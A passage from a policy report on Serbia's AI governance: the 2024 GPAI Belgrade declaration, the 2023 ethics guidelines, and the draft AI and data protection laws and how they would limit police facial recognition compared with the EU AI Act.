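The only substantive disagreement in the minutes was over UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, which states that AI should not be used for mass surveillance. GPAI's ministers had reaffirmed their commitment to the recommendation in a declaration in New Delhi in July (GPAI, 2024). In Belgrade someone suggested referring to it again, but Begović answered that members did not all agree on the reference and proposed keeping to the negotiated text. The reference would have been the declaration's only link to a text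 that opposes mass surveillance. The minutes do not name the members who objected or give their reasons, so they are not evidence that Serbia opposed the reference because of its cameras.

All delegations supported the wording, but one, which Begović told reporters was the EU, needed more time for internal approval. A working party of EU officials had the declaration on its agenda for 10 December, and on 18 December the member states' ambassadors chose to approve it by written procedure, in which governments vote by email without meeting. The Council of the European Union's *Written Procedure to approve the Ministerial Declaration* (2024) gave governments until noon on 19 December, and its *End of Written Procedure* (2024) records that all voted in favour that day. The EU had approved the July declaration in the same way, so the delay was no sign of doubts about Serbia. On 26 December the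 Serbian science ministry announced that all 44 countries and the EU had adopted the text.

### What the declaration commits members to

The declaration is short and mostly reaffirms earlier positions. In the text that GPAI (2024) published, the ministers committed to building on the OECD principles and to promoting AI that is safe, secure, "human-centric, ethical, rights-respecting and inclusive". They set no deadlines or targets and did not ask members to report on their domestic actions.

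Most of the specific promises concern GPAI's own work:

- continuing research and developing good practice on listed topics, which include jobs, privacy, intellectual property, agriculture, biotechnology and the environment
- making the results public so that countries outside GPAI can use them
- admitting new members, including developing countries
- meeting again in Bratislava in 2025

At the beginning of the declaration, the ministers reaffirmed individual liberty, democracy, the rule of law and the protection of human rights as shared values. The declaration does not mention surveillance, biometric data, facial recognition or the police, so a government could support all of it and still install facial recognition on public streets. The closest reference to these subjects is "data governance, protection and privacy" in the list of research topics.

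The ministers had been slightly firmer in Tokyo, at the meeting that welcomed Serbia. In the declaration GPAI (2022) issued there, they opposed "unlawful and irresponsible use" of AI that conflicted with their values, and the Belgrade text has no equivalent. Neither declaration mentions surveillance, but the Tokyo wording would have covered a police force that used facial recognition without a legal basis.

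Even the stronger wording would not have been legally binding, because the EU classified the Belgrade declaration as a non-binding instrument and GPAI membership carried no legal duties. Serbian courts could not strike down a police bill for conflicting with the declaration, and the Commissioner could not fine anyone under it.

The declaration does not call for AI regulation and contains no mechanism for it. It mentions "effective governance" only to observe that such governance benefits from international cooperation. The Serbian government described the declaration in stronger terms. The Government of Serbia's *Belgrade Declaration receives full support* gives the declaration's topic as "the regulation of artificial intelligence". On the day it was adopted, Begović said that it insisted on mechanisms for regulating AI legally and ethically (Tanjug, 2024).

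Begović was also right that the declaration was concerned with the gap between richer and poorer countries. The ministers recognised digital divides within and between countries and promised to work on strategies to bridge them. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources summarised the declaration in more measured terms than the Serbian government did, presenting support for it as a commitment to the OECD principles and stressing the value of a credible international evidence base.

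Begović also called the adoption a major diplomatic success, and the claim has some merit. Her ministry had to get 44 countries and the EU to agree on one text by consensus, only months after a merger had changed how the partnership worked. However, GPAI's ministers had adopted a declaration at each of their three previous meetings. Agreement was also easier to reach because the text contained no requests for governments to change their conduct.

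### The chairmanship in 2025 and Serbia's place in 2026

Serbia's visible role as co-chair was modest. In early 2025, France hosted a GPAI ministerial meeting in Paris with Serbia and Slovakia, according to Outsourcing Today's *Minister Bogdan Ivan spoke before over 50 ministers*. The two co-chairs formed a bureau to advise on the next summit, which Slovakia was to host.

In May, the Council of the European Union's *Global Partnership on AI Summit (Bratislava, 25-26 November 2025)* (2025) set out Slovakia's plan for that summit. Ministers would meet in Bratislava on 25 and 26 November and adopt a "Bratislava Declaration" to guide GPAI's work in 2026. The agenda included computing power and its energy needs, investment, AI safety, agriculture and the labour market.

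The events in Bratislava that week were mainly about education. Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, described three between 24 and 26 November: a high-level summit on AI, a ministerial meeting on AI in education and an OECD forum on education and skills. None was a GPAI Council meeting. The OECD's *GPAI Declarations*, which lists the texts ministers have adopted, includes no Bratislava declaration, and the Belgrade one is still the latest. The co-chairs' main plan for the year therefore seems not to have been carried out, although Slovakia, as host, bore more of the responsibility for it.

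The Council met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, under new co-chairs from Singapore and South Korea. In the published summary, ministers credited the partnership with linking research and policy, "guided by the 2024 GPAI Belgrade Declaration" (GPAI, 2026). This is the best evidence that the declaration had some use after the summit, but it is only a passing mention. Cormann had also mentioned some of the work the summary refers to, such as a toolkit for national AI policy, in his speech before ministers agreed on the declaration.

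Serbia remains a member, with seats in the Council and the Plenary and an equal say, but it no longer has a special role. Its officials have presented the chairmanship as proof of the country's standing. In the Government of Serbia's *Serbia dedicated partner in advancement, application of artificial intelligence*, Begović described the summit as recognition of Serbia as a capable partner in developing AI responsibly. In December 2025, Badža went further and credited Serbia with a growing reputation for "driving critical regulation", although it had no AI law at the time.

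The chairmanship is weak evidence for either claim. A simple majority was enough to elect Serbia, and the rules did not require members to examine how a candidate's police used AI before voting. Countries that join today must show they actively promote responsible AI "grounded in human rights", both at home and abroad, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Saudi Arabia was one of the two countries that joined by February 2026, which suggests members apply this condition loosely.

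## From the 2023 ethics guidelines to the unfinished AI law

During its GPAI chairmanship, Serbia had ethics guidelines for AI but no AI law. The government adopted the guidelines in March 2023, three months after it withdrew the second police bill.

### The ethics guidelines

The guidelines are based on four principles: AI systems should be explainable and open to checking, respect human dignity, do no harm and treat people fairly. They also set seven practical conditions, including human oversight, technical safety, data protection and accountability. These conditions closely match the seven requirements that an EU expert group published in 2019. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes that the guidelines also incorporate the principles of UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, the text that ministers left out of the Belgrade declaration.

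The government recommends that public bodies and companies follow the guidelines when they set up or use AI systems. Organisations can use a questionnaire to assess their own systems against the conditions. Because the guidelines are only a recommendation, an organisation can skip the questionnaire or ignore a bad result without penalty.

There is little evidence that anyone uses the ethics guidelines. At an event held by NALED, a Serbian business association, Dragiša Mišković of the AI institute gave a system that automatically anonymises court decisions as an example of AI already in use in the public sector. He did not say whether anyone had assessed it against the guidelines. NALED, which has a seat in the working group on the AI law, argues that guidelines alone cannot deal effectively with misuse.

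### The moving deadlines

The first working group on an AI law had until 31 March 2025 to produce a draft. The deadline then moved to the middle of 2025, and the government missed that too. Its second strategy, adopted in January 2025, allowed more time. Chambers reports that the government planned to adopt and fully implement AI legislation by the end of 2027, while Šokinjov writes in *Pravni i etički principi regulisanja veštačke inteligencije* that the law should enter into force by then.

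The timetable became shorter again in June 2026, when Dan's *Srbija bi do kraja godine mogla dobiti prvi zakon o AI* (2026) reported from a presentation that Serbia could have its first AI law by the end of the year. According to RTS, Marija Gnjatović, a state secretary in the science ministry, said on 14 August that the deadline was December and that Serbia was not late. That is true by the strategy's timetable but not by the working group's. Even the strategy's timetable leaves little room for delay, because the current text gives companies 12 months to comply, so a law adopted in December 2026 would take full effect around the end of 2027.

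The shorter timetable is linked to EU money. The EU's Growth Plan offers the Western Balkans up to €6 billion in grants and loans between 2024 and 2027, of which Serbia can receive about €1.6 billion. The European Commission pays in instalments as governments complete promised reforms. According to Vreme's *Veštačka inteligencija po srpskoj meri*, Serbia must adopt an AI law by the end of 2026, among other reforms, to receive the money. If it misses the date, the Commission would withhold only the part attached to the AI law and would normally give the government another year to adopt it.

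CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Serbia* describes alignment with the EU AI Act as an expected part of Serbia's accession to the EU, with no precise timeline. The Growth Plan sets a date for that alignment and ties a payment to it.

On 6 October 2026 the law had no official draft, only a working version. Vreme wrote that the approaching elections put further pressure on the schedule. Serbian ministries normally have to hold a public debate of at least 20 days on a major new law before the government sends it to parliament. If the ministry published a draft at the start of December, the debate would end only days before the new year. Early elections could stop the process, since a dissolved parliament does not pass ordinary laws and an outgoing government can propose new ones only in limited circumstances.

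### What the working version contains

NALED's *Zakon o veštačkoj inteligenciji* summarises the working version of the law in detail. The working group had met only once when NALED wrote the summary, which suggests that the ministry had largely started again after the missed deadlines of 2025. NALED warned that the text would change.

The working version sorts AI systems by risk, as the EU AI Act does. Developers of video games and spam filters would have no new duties. Chatbots and deepfakes would need labels identifying them as AI. High-risk systems would be legal under strict conditions, and some uses would be illegal. The prohibited uses correspond to the eight in the EU Act as adopted in 2024:

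- manipulating people without their awareness
- exploiting the vulnerabilities of groups such as children or the elderly
- profiling people in ways that lead to unjustified bad treatment
- predicting crime solely from a person's profile
- collecting photos indiscriminately to build facial recognition databases
- recognising emotions at work or in education
- using biometric data to infer race, beliefs or sexual orientation
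- remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features) in real time in public places, with exceptions

The high-risk class covers ten areas, including hiring, credit, policing, border control, courts and elections. Healthcare is a separate area, whereas the EU covers most medical AI through its medical device rules.

Producers of high-risk systems would have to manage risks throughout a system's life, keep technical documentation, log events automatically and make human oversight possible. Their training data would have to represent the people and places where the system will operate. NALED gives the example of a model for awarding farm subsidies that is trained only on data from large agricultural companies and then rejects small farmers.

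Before a high-risk system goes into use, it would have to be checked against these requirements. Producers could check some classes themselves, but an accredited outside body would have to check the most sensitive systems. A new AI agency would then confirm the result and enter the system in a partly public register. Public authorities would also have to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before introducing it, and record the assessment in the register. If this applied to the police, residents could learn from the public part of the register which systems the interior ministry runs. The ministry has refused to give them this information about its cameras.

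Some duties in the draft law go further than the EU's. Producers would have to keep automatic logs for at least ten years, while the EU AI Act sets a minimum of six months for logs and requires ten years only for documentation. They would also have to register every general-purpose model, such as the language models behind chatbots, before offering it in Serbia, while the EU requires notification only for the most powerful ones. Because Serbia is a small market, the extra paperwork could lead foreign developers to release models there late or not at all.

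The draft law's fines are much lower than the EU's. A company that sold or used a prohibited system would pay between 200,000 and 2 million dinars (roughly €1,700 to €17,000). The EU Act allows up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Two million dinars is the usual ceiling for companies under Serbia's law on misdemeanours, so the low figure is not specific to AI. Large companies would have more to fear from the agency's power to withdraw a system from the market or ban it permanently.

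Start-ups would get a regulatory sandbox in the State Data Centre for testing AI systems, with simplified and often free access. In one of NALED's examples, developers test credit-scoring models on anonymised or synthetic data with no connection to real banking systems. Testing a high-risk system outside the sandbox would require the agency's approval for each test and written consent from the people involved.

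The transition periods do not fit together well. The science ministry would have nine months to write the detailed rules. The agency would have 12 months to set up the register and get the first outside assessment bodies accredited, and companies would have the same 12 months to make their existing systems comply. A company that needs an outside certificate might have no accredited body to issue one until its own deadline arrives.

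### The case for the law

Gnjatović argues that Serbia needs the law because people already use AI in every sector. In *Srbija uskoro dobija prvi zakon o veštačkoj inteligenciji* (2026), she said that the law would regulate the risks of using AI, not the technology itself, and that a human would always make the final decision. In August she said that it would protect citizens' health and safety and support start-ups, according to *Zakon o veštačkoj inteligenciji biće usvojen do decembra ove godine* (2026).

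NALED's case is more commercial. It wants legal certainty for companies, rules that match the EU's, and a law that does not hold back the domestic industry. Irena Đorđević Šušić of NALED welcomed the sandbox but said access should be simple, fast and, where possible, free for start-ups. Neda Trifunović of the start-up Reputeo warned that too much regulation without incentives could slow innovation. NALED made its case at a StarTech event. StarTech is an $8 million project NALED runs with the tobacco company Philip Morris International and with government support.

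These are good arguments for a law, and critics of the working version mostly accept that Serbia needs one. Their objections are about how the state's own use of AI is controlled, which Gnjatović and NALED have said much less about.

### Where it departs from the EU AI Act

Ana Toskić Cvetinović of Partners Serbia, one of the groups that analysed the police's first impact assessment, told Vreme that the working version's structure is almost a copy of the EU Act. But she thinks the drafters deliberately left out the parts that matter most in a country with weak rule of law and few independent institutions.

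| Point | EU AI Act | Working version |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | Exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Exempts systems for military and security purposes |
| Regulator | National authorities must act independently and impartially | Government appoints the agency's director and approves its budget |
| Civil society and academia | Places in an EU advisory forum, plus a panel of independent scientists | No monitoring role, according to Toskić Cvetinović |
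| Sensitive data | Producers may use it to correct bias, under strict conditions | Some guarantees missing, according to Toskić Cvetinović |
| Live biometric identification by police | Listed purposes only, with prior approval from a court or independent authority | Exceptional use with a court order, limited in time and area |

Toskić Cvetinović considers the defence exemption the biggest problem. The EU exempts defence because its member states are responsible for their own national security and can regulate military AI themselves. She argues that this reasoning does not apply to a country outside the EU, and cites reports of a drone factory opened in Belgrade with Israeli cooperation as a reason to regulate military AI. Serbia's parliament is free to exempt defence, but Serbia has not yet written the national rules that would then govern military AI.

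The word "security" in the exemption could matter even more. NALED's example is a defence ministry analysing data for national defence, but a broader reading could also cover the BIA, the security agency with an agreement on access to the airport's cameras, or even the police. The EU Act applies to ordinary police work. If the Serbian exemption covered police work, it would cancel the limits on facial recognition elsewhere in the text.

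A regulator appointed by the government can still be independent. Spain's AI supervisory agency, for example, is attached to a ministry. Independence depends on how hard it is to dismiss the regulator's director, cut its budget or overrule its decisions. Because the government would control both appointment and funding, the Serbian agency would need strong protection elsewhere in the law. Toskić Cvetinović says that under the current text it would not be independent at all. The Commissioner would share supervision, which helps, but the agency would hold the main powers to approve and stop systems.

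The EU's advisory forum and scientific panel work at EU level, so a country copying only the national duties would end up without them. This partly explains the missing role for civil society. Serbia would still need a substitute, because it cannot rely on EU bodies to oversee its authorities. The working version provides for an expert AI Council, but its job is to advise the government on strategy and on the law's effects on the economy and education.

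Developers may need sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, to find out whether a system discriminates against a minority. The EU Act therefore lets producers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data is insufficient, and they must restrict access to it and delete it afterwards. The working version of Serbia's law also requires producers to look for hidden bias. Toskić Cvetinović says that some of its provisions lack safeguards found in the EU Act and in Serbia's own data protection law, including for health and social protection data.

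Both texts prohibit live biometric identification in public places, with exceptions, and let police start without approval in an emergency if they request it within 24 hours. The EU Act also limits the purposes to finding missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. NALED's summary mentions a court order and limits of time and area, but no list of purposes. Without such a list, a judge could approve live facial recognition for a minor offence, or at a protest where police expected one.

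The prohibition also covers only real-time identification. Police could still record a crowd and search the footage for faces later, as the interior ministry planned in 2022. Under the EU Act, police need approval for such a search within 48 hours at the latest, except for the initial identification of a suspect, and may not search without a link to a crime or a missing person. NALED's summary lists biometrics among the high-risk uses but mentions no equivalent rule. The boundary between high-risk and prohibited uses is also still unclear, since the summary's example of a permitted high-risk system recognises airport passengers in real time.

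### The draft data protection law

A separate bill for a new data protection law could restrict police cameras more tightly. Milan Marinović, then Commissioner, expected it to be drafted by the end of June 2026, according to Beta Briefing. The justice ministry published the draft on 30 July and took comments until 10 September.

The draft has 175 articles, compared with 102 in the current law. According to Mijatovic, anyone using a high-risk AI system to process personal data would first need an impact assessment and an opinion from the Commissioner. Companies could cite "legitimate interest" to train AI on personal data without consent only in exceptional cases where that interest outweighed people's rights. They would also have to label synthetic audio and video.

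Toskić Cvetinović is more critical of the draft. She told Vreme that it would restrict citizens' rights when someone processes their data for AI, and that she sees what looks like a coordinated intention to lower protection across the two laws. Some restrictions can have practical reasons. For example, deleting one person's data from a trained model is much harder than deleting it from a database. But the EU's GDPR allows governments to restrict such rights only where this is necessary and proportionate, and technical inconvenience to a developer is a weak justification. The draft can therefore move closer to the GDPR in its structure, as its other new rules suggest, and still weaken individual rights over data used for AI, where people may need them most.

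The most important provision for the Belgrade cameras is a reported ban on "remote, mass, and indiscriminate biometric identification" through video surveillance. The description comes from Captain Compliance, a company that sells privacy software. How much the ban covers depends on the bill's exact wording.

The ban would clearly forbid police from connecting a camera on a Belgrade square to the database of identity card and passport photos and using software to name everyone who walks past. It is less clear whether it would forbid them from searching the crowd for ten wanted people. The software would still make a biometric template of every passer-by, which was SHARE Foundation's objection to the 2022 bill, but it would identify only people on the list, so police could say that the search is targeted. A ban on mass biometric *processing* would cover this search, but a ban on mass *identification*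 might not.

A later search for one person in stored footage would be even easier to defend as targeted. Police would still need a legal basis for processing biometric data, and the Commissioner's prior opinion if the system counted as high-risk. The draft would also limit the storage of surveillance footage to six months, but the police bill of April 2026 sets a minimum of 30 days and no maximum.

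The police might not be fully bound by either limit. The draft puts data processing by law enforcement and security bodies in a separate part, and the general rules apply to them only secondarily. If the ban is in the general part, it would bind shops and apartment buildings, but police might rely on a more specific rule. Enforcement would also be difficult because Serbian law allows misdemeanour fines against the officials responsible, but not against state bodies.

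The AI law could supply that more specific rule. Its working version would let a court approve live facial recognition on the square, but the data protection law might prohibit the same search as mass identification. If parliament passed both texts unchanged, police could argue that the court order overrides the ban, and anyone the camera had scanned could argue that it does not. The drafters could prevent that dispute by stating in the AI law whether the ban applies to court-approved searches.
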